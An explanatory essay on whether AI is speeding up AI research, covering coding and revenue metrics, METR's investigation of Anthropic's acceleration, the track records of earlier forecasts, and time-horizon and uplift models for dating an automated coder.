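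Anthropic has run into the same limit and says human review of code is now a bottleneck. According to an article published by O'Reilly, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, said in June that verification, review and security slowed her team down, but that writing code rarely did any more. AI may loosen these limits too. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website if it had checked every change.

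Unshipped code is a weaker objection to a forecast about AI research than to one about the software industry. A researcher can run a script once to learn which of two training methods works better and then delete it, so the script never appears in a count of releases.

### Revenue and adoption

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He found that the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. These figures leave out Google, whose AI sales are hard to separate from the rest of its sales.

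Part of that apparent acceleration comes from adding two companies together. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, though neither company's growth has sped up. But Anthropic's growth did speed up sharply in the first three months of 2026, when its revenue roughly tripled. Todd doubted that this pace could continue, because there wasn't enough computing power to serve so many customers.

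Payment shows that customers expect agents to be useful, and repeated payment shows that they haven't been badly disappointed. Customers can still make the errors that affect self-reports, as most of METR's developers kept using Cursor after it had slowed them down. A finance department looking at a large bill is probably harder to fool. But even if agents haven't improved, revenue rises when customers discover an ability that agents have had for months. Revenue is good evidence that the excitement has some basis, but much weaker evidence about whether a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027 or 2035, because customers pay for what agents can do now.

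Adoption figures have the same limits. *Agentic Much?* (2026) examined 128,018 GitHub projects and estimated that 22–29% were using coding agents by 21 February 2026, which is very high for such a new technology. According to Anthropic, GitHub received about a billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) found a rise in new software packages, but warns that such counts don't establish how much usable software resulted or that agents caused the increase.

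How people's use of a product changes over time is more informative than how many have tried it. OpenAI reports that daily use of an account is about 50% higher six months after it opens than in the first month, and that people try twice as many kinds of task, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. Use therefore seems to grow rather than fall as the novelty fades, unless OpenAI counted only the accounts that stayed active.

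The spending most relevant to AI research is the AI companies' own. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices, but it does give up computing power that could otherwise train models or serve customers. The researchers don't pay for the agents they use, however, so some may use them without much regard for the expense.

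## METR's investigation inside Anthropic

Forecasters care more about how fast AI models improve than about lines of code, finished tasks or spending on agents, which describe what goes into the research. Outsiders normally see only the models a company releases, but in the autumn of 2026 METR saw some of Anthropic's unreleased models. On 5 November it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably the main reason.

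### What METR could see

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees on topics agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic specialists in measuring acceleration met with them often and collected data for them.

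Anthropic gave METR data far beyond what companies usually share. thezvi quotes METR's summary, which lists benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, and the history of improvements in pre-training and reinforcement learning. METR also saw headcounts, spending on agents, counts of merged code, staff surveys by team, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own.

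Anthropic declined a small number of METR's requests as too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It relied instead on scores that Anthropic had recorded. METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information before publication, and it cut a great deal from the report of about 100 pages.

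### The scores of unreleased models

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Much of the case depends on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express reports that three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones by dating each from the day when most Anthropic employees got access to it.

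Without these models, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time jump above an otherwise unchanged trend. Even thezvi, who doubted that argument, calls it a valid reading of the public data. By Anthropic's figures, its earlier models had gained about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above their trend line. A year of ordinary progress plus one such jump comes to 19.4 points, which looks like a 1.4x acceleration even if the underlying pace hasn't changed.

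If progress made a single jump, later models should stay a fixed distance above the old trend line, but if the pace increased, they should keep moving further above it. The newest unreleased models made a lasting increase in pace look more likely. Infobae explains that they are also why METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7x in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimates ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

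| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to before |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5x |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7x |
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) |
| The same, with other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| The same, including other developers' models | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x (1.3x to 3x plausible) |

Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for why the 1.4x estimate is so much lower than the 1.9x estimate. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The true acceleration is probably smaller than 1.9x if the first explanation is right, but the 1.4x estimate could be the misleading one if the second is right.

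METR's overall judgement applies to "well-specified tasks" and draws partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Most, but not all, of those who worked on the project thought the pace had about doubled, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the truth was closer to 1.3x or 3x.

### Why a 12x employee doesn't make a 12x company

METR gave very little weight to the Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity gain at about 12x. They voted by adding emoji to a message.

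A person's output and a company's progress are different quantities, a larger problem that more careful polling wouldn't have fixed. Suppose a researcher needs two days to program an experiment and five days to run it and study the result. If AI makes her 12 times as fast at programming, the experiment takes about 5.2 days instead of seven, so she finishes it only 1.35 times as fast.

She can do better by running several experiments at once, as people at Anthropic seem to do. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. But most of these ideas weren't worth two days of anyone's time before, so on average they are probably less promising than the ones people already tried. The extra experiments also compete with colleagues' experiments for the same chips.

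Ryan Greenblatt allows for the shortage of computing power by approximating the pace of progress as researcher uplift to the power of 0.55. A true researcher uplift of 12x would then make progress 12^0.55, or 3.9, times as fast. That is still above the top of METR's range, so limited computing power can't explain the whole gap. Most of the remainder probably comes from employees counting work they wouldn't have done without AI. Redwood Research had likewise thought it very unlikely that the 4x reported for Mythos Preview was a true uplift across all the staff's work.

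The interviews and surveys are consistent with a doubling of the pace of progress, but they are weak evidence for it, because staff would probably have reported dramatic gains whether the pace had risen by 30% or tripled. The interviews were more useful for finding out what had changed. Although Anthropic's staff rate their AI highly, one employee said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup, which gave METR an explanation other than AI to consider.

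### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR had reasons to expect no large acceleration. Improvements get harder to find as a field advances, and AI progress depends heavily on growing computing power, so a company would need a very large increase in some other input to double the pace.

METR is confident that training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause Anthropic's progress to speed up. The company's training compute kept growing, and it presumably still accounts for much of the progress, but it didn't start growing faster.

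METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. Anthropic's staff had no consensus about that share.

If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then Anthropic would be improving its models at 1.2 times the old pace without the additional help from AI. That help therefore multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. By Greenblatt's approximation, this requires a researcher uplift of about 2.5x, which matches Thomas Kwa's central estimate from Anthropic's merged code. The two estimates are weaker confirmation of each other than the match suggests, because Kwa also works at METR, his figure was for the spring and covered only coding agents, and METR's full range of 1.3x to 3x corresponds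 to uplifts from 1.4x to 4x. These figures also leave out the help that Anthropic's researchers were already getting from AI before October 2025.

Nearly all of this help still consists of assisting people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life", early indications that it might soon do so. For a forecaster waiting for a Superhuman AI Researcher, this limit matters as much as the doubling. Anthropic could have reached its October pace with people making all the main decisions, so the doubling doesn't show that AI can make them. Progress toward a Superhuman AI Researcher can still speed up before anyone has built one, as the doubling shows.

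METR looked for limits in algorithms, data, and the computing power available for training and experiments that might slow the speedup. It found no sign of a limit that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and it sees a significant risk that better models will accelerate research even more. But METR is not confident in this finding, because its understanding of these limits changed several times during the 11 weeks as more detailed data arrived. Another month of data might have changed it again, so forecasters shouldn't be confident in the finding either.

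### Ways the estimate could be wrong

The index consists of tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR cautioned the acceleration may be limited to such tasks and not extend to "messy" ones. The concern is serious because AI companies can train models most easily on work that a computer can check. Later that month, METR's open-ended tasks showed that the best models could do very badly when a job required judgement. A company could therefore double its pace on the index while making much slower progress toward an AI that can choose research directions.

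The ratio also depends on Anthropic's growth in the slower baseline period, 2023 to 2025, and METR considered reasons to think that growth was unusually low. If a normal pace for a company in its position would have been 25% faster, the acceleration falls from 1.9x to about 1.5x, and some of the change would be a recovery from a slow patch. A recovery ends once the company has caught up, whereas a speedup caused by AI could keep growing in later years.

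OpenAI's scores on its own version of the index, by comparison, had been rising only about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate for the best models from all companies. The scales may not match exactly, and Anthropic may have been ahead in using AI for research. Still, a forecaster shouldn't assume that every leading company had doubled its pace.

METR's figure could be too low for three reasons. Several growth rates seemed to have increased again recently, and a full-year average would understate the current pace. The index has also sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world usefulness. Finally, Anthropic's models now score near the maximum on more and more of its benchmarks, which makes further improvements harder to measure. Together, these doubts justify METR's wide range, but they don't clearly favour a lower estimate over a higher one.

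### What readers have to take on trust

METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could tell readers when a conclusion depended on redacted material, but not what the material was. Much of this material also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

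The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. A reader who knows only the public AECI analysis would arrive at 1.9x, very close to METR's overall judgement, though perhaps with more weight on the lower estimates. But that reader has almost no way to check whether AI caused 80% of the acceleration or whether a bottleneck is approaching, and these claims matter most for extending the trend into 2027.

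METR's conclusions are therefore a kind of testimony, but much better than a programmer's post or a staff poll. METR saw the relevant records, spent 11 weeks on them and explained how it might be wrong. It is also unlikely to hype AI, since it ran the trial in which AI slowed programmers down. According to thezvi, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, so its finding resembles a sceptic's change of mind.

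METR's independence is good but incomplete. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free tokens. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions, which gives it a reason to be gentle, but it still criticised the redactions.

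Anthropic also influenced what METR could investigate. Midway through the investigation, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. The check had little to do with the pace of progress, but its cancellation shows that an invited investigator can examine only what the company continues to allow.

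Anthropic's August risk report is evidence that the company did not steer METR toward an impressive figure, although it had a motive to do so because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR also read. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate the speedup implied by one important indicator, and got 1.97x. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

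The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, but it matters because Anthropic's safety rules treat dramatic acceleration as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that, on her reading of the evidence and Anthropic's rules, the company had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

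### The responses

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day of publication in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, said METR had been completely free to form them, and accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

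Keeping information from competitors is a reasonable argument for hiding a training method, but a much weaker one for hiding how large an effect was or how sure Anthropic's researchers were about its cause, because a competitor can learn little from a bare number. Some numbers could reveal a method indirectly, and outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions were of that sort. The commercial reason would apply even if the details were harmless. thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators read the evidence without giving it to competitors.

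Zvi Mowshowitz (Thezvi) was more puzzled by other people's surprise than by the findings. People inside the companies had been saying for months that what they knew implied short timelines, and he asks why anyone expected METR to react differently once it saw the same information. He changed his own views only slightly. He thinks people who change their views a lot in response to the report are probably wise to do so, but that the change shows they had made a mistake earlier.

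He is right that the report should have surprised attentive readers less than it did. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5x in the system card for Opus 5.5, and it later published another of about 1.7x. Someone who believed those numbers had little reason to react strongly to 1.9x, particularly since all three estimates rely on largely the same index and so aren't independent.

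It was reasonable to doubt the insiders' warnings, since AI companies contain optimists whether or not research is speeding up. METR could have found that the pace hadn't changed, or that new chips fully explained the speedup, and it would probably have said so. Its agreement with the insiders therefore adds evidence that another insider's agreement would not. A forecaster who had reasonably given the insiders little weight in October could make a large update in November.

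There is also a case for updating less than many people did. The doubling concerns one company and tasks that are easy to grade, and some equally good analyses of the same scores give much lower figures. Brinsa calls this a lot of uncertainty for a number that carries policy weight. Anyone can check the released models, but they show only part of what Anthropic had built, so going back to them would be a mistake. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, points out that the acceleration becomes visible only when the internal models are included.

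McCandlish promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of its progress, including where the company stands against its scaling policy. Dated scores for every internal model since 2023 would be far more useful in that analysis than another average from a staff poll, because outsiders could test whether the earlier period was unusually slow.

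## How earlier forecasts by insiders, experts and forecasters turned out

METR's November report largely agreed with what AI company staff had been saying for months. Whether to believe such people sooner next time depends partly on their record, and many earlier forecasts can now be checked. In recent years, people who expected fast progress have usually been more accurate about what AI would be able to do. But nobody has a track record of predicting when something as broad as AGI will arrive.

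### Todd's scores

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

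Todd started with his own forecasts. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. In August he joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute repeats every few months. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the panel's members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. This let Todd compare his answers with other people's as well as with events.

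| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
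| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were higher than most people's but still far too low. His time horizon forecast of six hours was more accurate. Only his forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

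He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also measured progress in percentage points when he should have used ratios. If a score has doubled from 2% to 4%, similar progress should later take it from 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

These results are not fully independent, because someone who guessed the overall speed of progress correctly would have looked right on nearly every row. Todd chose the forecasts and scored them himself, over only 18 months, and most of them concern easily measured quantities. The cautious forecasters did well on the wider economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

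Insiders look much worse in a different selection of forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five it had graded by September, only one had come true, the prediction that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, so a list of them will make almost any group look rash. Hit-or-miss grading also doesn't distinguish a prediction that comes true six months late from one that never does, a difference forecasters need to know.

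### Two forecasting panels and a survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament covers a longer period. Its superforecasters and experts stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The institute later checked some of the AI forecasts. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and AI experts had given them 24.6%. You On AI's *The 9.7 Percent* repeats these figures.

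*A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) adds in its full headline that they were all wrong. That is a little harsh on the experts, who assigned about two and a half times as much probability to what happened as the superforecasters did. How badly the superforecasters failed depends on how closely the questions were connected. Three independent outcomes with a 10% probability each would all happen about once in a thousand times. If one burst of progress caused all three, the result is closer to a single one-in-ten surprise. Still, superforecasters did worse than AI experts both here and in Todd's review, which covered different questions and a later period, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

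Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The survey was also about right on RE-Bench's research problems. Its forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, was too low, at 60% when the result was 72.6%. Its forecast for Cybench, a computer security benchmark, was 20 percentage points too low.

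A good forecasting record can go out of date quickly, as happened with FrontierMath. After OpenAI's o3 model, the best score was 24% (odds of about 0.32). It rose to 40.7% by the end of 2025, roughly doubling the odds, and to 94% by September 2026, multiplying them by another 23. If the scores are comparable, someone who projected the 2025 pace forward perfectly would have expected about 55% by September 2026.

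Mathematical research surprised people even more. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's model proved its Navier–Stokes result in September 2026. Todd had given such a solution only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy", a serious error that should count when sceptics' forecasts are assessed.

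### "90 percent of the code"

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the most debated insider prediction, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025, transcript). He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...".

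The word "may" makes the second statement much weaker than the first, though people often repeat both as firm predictions. Amodei also said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure, and this prediction has held up well.

He didn't make clear whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, he was plainly wrong, since most GitHub projects in one large study still weren't using coding agents in February 2026. But he introduced the prediction with "what we are finding", which suggests he meant Anthropic's own code, and he later defended it by pointing to Anthropic and companies it works with.

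The claim was doubtful even for Anthropic. About seven months after the prediction, Amodei told Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, that it was "absolutely true" within the company. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the code, Amodei said it did on many teams, but "not uniformly". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research judged the prediction false because AI was then writing only about half of the code that Anthropic merged. He expected AI to reach 90% nine to 15 months after the original prediction. Anthropic put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% after 14 months, so the late end of his range looks about right.

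Greenblatt also worked out how much the miss should count as evidence. He read Amodei as giving about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, and so a 35% chance of missing it. Greenblatt thinks he would have given a miss a little over twice that probability. The miss is therefore only weak evidence for his view of AI progress over Amodei's, with a likelihood ratio of just over 2.

He was more troubled that Amodei seemed to claim success. He advises readers not to put much trust in Amodei's offhand figures, but he trusts precise claims in Anthropic's system cards because the company has more ways of catching errors there. In early 2026, Amodei told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. That margin is too wide for a forecast that everything will change within two years, though it would be reasonable for a forecast ten years ahead.

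### Powerful AI by early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic also wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, able to work alone for days or weeks and to run in millions of copies. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published that November, Greenblatt found that Anthropic's confidence varied between documents. Anthropic stated this expectation in a blog post about its advice to the White House, but in the advice itself it wrote only that such systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. In an essay the post cited, Amodei allowed that they might take much longer.

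Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant about a 50% chance, and made the prediction testable. Powerful AI would have to be able to run AI research with virtually no human help, do nearly all the remote work of most scientific companies and automate the vast majority of remote office jobs. If AI obviously couldn't do any of this by the start of July 2027, the prediction would be false. He gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

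His main reason was that it required progress far above the trend. He sketched what 2026 would have to look like for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027. By September 2026, AI would have to make research engineers about five times as productive and usually complete engineering tasks that take a person many months. He expected progress to be three or four times slower.

His own forecasts were too slow on the public measures. Based on METR's trend, he expected a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models had reached both by May. He expected AI companies' annualised revenue to be around $100 billion by May 2027, and two of them passed that in July 2026. But the schedule he worked out for Anthropic was much less accurate, at least on the work OpenAI has measured, where agents still couldn't complete most four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help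 in October 2026.

Greenblatt has revised his forecast both down and up. At the start of 2025, he put the probability of full automation of AI research within a few years at around 25%. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he roughly halved his probability of this happening within three years. By April 2026, he had roughly doubled his probability of it happening by the end of 2028, to just under 30%. He probably lowered his estimate too far after GPT-5, but he published numbers and reasons each time, so readers can see what went wrong.

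Anthropic's prediction hasn't failed yet. thezvi reports that in November Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of one in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Greenblatt's version of powerful AI has to do more than a Superhuman AI Researcher, so Anthropic will probably miss its date even if such a researcher arrives on time. If powerful AI came in December 2027, Greenblatt would be right about the deadline, but Anthropic's forecast would still be much closer than the AI academics' median of 2047.

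### Forecasting a trend and forecasting AGI

Forecasters can learn from their errors about benchmark scores and revenue because new figures come out every few months, but AGI arrives at most once, and people may not agree that it has. A commenter on Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* recalled that in 2023 Amodei forecast something that sounded a lot like AGI within two to three years. That period ended in 2026, and whether he was right depends mostly on how AGI is defined.

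Public verdicts on these forecasts differ so much partly because commentators are mostly judging different claims. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, says predictions that AGI is near are far off the mark, while Todd says almost everyone underestimated AI. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, thinks people who predicted rapid improvement were clearly right, and finds the lack of disruption to jobs and growth all the more puzzling for it.

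Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, got the second kind of prediction wrong in 2016, when he said radiologists would be obsolete within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation from this June. Cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans rather than employ fewer radiologists. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who only interpreted scans and never talked to patients. Hinton understood neural networks well, and about a hundred approved AI systems now interpret scans, but he didn't know what else radiologists did.

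A forecast of AI taking over AI research is less prone to that mistake, because AI researchers know their own jobs. They still don't know how much better AI has to get. Suppose agents could take over once their 50% time horizon reached a working month, or about 167 hours. GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon would have to double twice, which would take eight months at the fast rate of four months per doubling and 14 months at the old rate of seven. If agents needed a horizon of a working century instead, that would take about 12 doublings, or four to seven years. Disagreement about the required horizon therefore changes the wait by a factor of six, while disagreement about the doubling rate changes it by less than a factor of two. A forecaster's success with FrontierMath is little evidence that they are right about the required horizon.

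The same caution applies to the forecasters who did badly. In 2022, the superforecasters gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060 and a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. Neither date has passed, but their low forecasts for AI's abilities are a good reason to distrust those numbers, since people who expect slow progress usually expect advanced AI to arrive late.

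### Whether the optimists were lucky

People who always expect fast progress look wise whenever progress is fast. The past two years were unusually favorable to them because progress sped up in 2024 and stayed fast. But a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, described by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. If the recent methods stop working, expecting fast progress could again be a bigger mistake than expecting slow progress.

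The optimists can reasonably reply that they have been right for longer than one burst of progress, since the institute's tournament closed in 2022, well before reasoning models, and its forecasts already proved too low. Todd also named causes in advance. He argued in March 2025 that pre-training, reinforcement learning, longer computation before answering and better harnesses would all keep producing gains through 2028, and so far they have. That is harder to get right by luck than a single score. Forecasters who now expect a return to the slower pace should be able to say what will cause it. Todd's own forecast was less accurate because he assumed a partial return without any particular reason to expect one.

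Insiders' recent record is good, but their dates are still imprecise. Anthropic made its early-2027 prediction about two years ahead. Todd's rule is that the real wait will be one to three times the stated one, which gives a range of early 2027 to early 2031 if delays grow in proportion to the length of the forecast, which is far from certain. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set March 2028 as its goal for automated AI research, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the company's dates might be quite wrong. The same rule puts the late end of the range for that goal at about the start of 2033.

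## Turning the evidence into dates

A forecast date for a milestone depends on how capable AI is now, how fast it is improving and how capable it must become. The AI Futures Project publishes its guesses for all three, and it publicly revised its forecasts several times in the year to November 2026. It uses benchmark scores, trials, staff polls, revenue and its members' own impressions, so its calculations show how much each kind of evidence can change a forecast.

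### The missing threshold

The group's original method extends the trend in METR's time horizon (the length of task that agents complete at a stated success rate) until it reaches the length an Automated Coder (AC) would need. Nobody knows that length, but Daniel Kokotajlo had estimated it at three years for an 80% success rate. In April 2026 he cut his estimate to one year, which the AI Futures Project attributes to "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6".

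METR had already measured Opus 4.6, and the group had added its score to the trend. The cut was a separate judgement, which made one user's impression a parameter in a benchmark forecast. A sensible argument for the cut is that if agents with a horizon of about an hour were already more useful than Kokotajlo had expected, he had probably overestimated the horizon they would need to replace programmers. But the resulting earlier date can't then be used as benchmark evidence that his impression was right.

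How much the cut matters depends on whether each doubling of the horizon takes as long as the one before. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 63 minutes in February 2026. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours from there takes about 10.9 doublings, and three working years takes about 12.5. The table starts with a doubling time of four months, Kokotajlo's estimate in April.

| Later doublings | AC needs one working year | AC needs three working years |
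|---|---|---|
| Each takes 10% less time than the last | May 2028 | July 2028 |
| Each takes four months | Autumn 2029 | Spring 2030 |
| Each takes 10% more time than the last | Early 2032 | Autumn 2033 |

In the first row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. That would make sense if agents eventually recover from errors so reliably that longer tasks stop being harder. The row's dates are close to Kokotajlo's April median of mid-2028, although his model is more complicated. In that row, cutting the requirement from three years to one brings AC forward by only two months, so his impression of Opus 4.6 probably mattered much less than his view that doublings would speed up.

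In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reports that changing this one assumption could move the predicted date of AC from 2028 to 2049 in the AI Futures Project's full model. He suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to settle which assumption is right, and suggests forecasting from more direct measures such as uplift.

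### Extrapolating uplift

By August, uplift had become the group's favourite method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Since 1x means no effect, they extrapolate uplift minus 1, which is the gain from AI. If the gain doubles every D months, then after t months:

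uplift − 1 = (present uplift − 1) × 2^(t/D)

Replacing the uplift on the left with the target for AC and solving for t gives the wait:

t = D × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20x. The gain, which is the uplift minus one, must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, these estimates put AC in May 2028. The other rows change one input at a time.

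| Present uplift | Doubling time | Target | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | Spring 2030 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | September 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | November 2027 |
| 2x | 9 months | 20x | Autumn 2029 |

The 32x target is the full model's median. Kokotajlo chose a lower target because companies can also use AI for coding tasks that AI does less efficiently than people, and the full model doesn't account for this. The 1.04x comes from METR's second trial, and Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound. The 4x comes from Anthropic's spring poll on Mythos Preview. His 2x lies between them, and he also took into account a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research of a 1.7x uplift for all AI research labour.

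The method's main attraction is that its forecast depends little on the chosen target. Raising the target from 20x to 32x delays AC by less than four months, whereas changing an assumption about time horizons can delay it by two decades. An error in the present gain also has a limited effect, since halving the gain always delays AC by exactly one doubling time. An error in the doubling time, however, lengthens or shortens the whole wait.

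Kwa's model suggests why the gain might grow exponentially. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. The uplift is then 1/(1 − f), so:

uplift − 1 = f / (1 − f)

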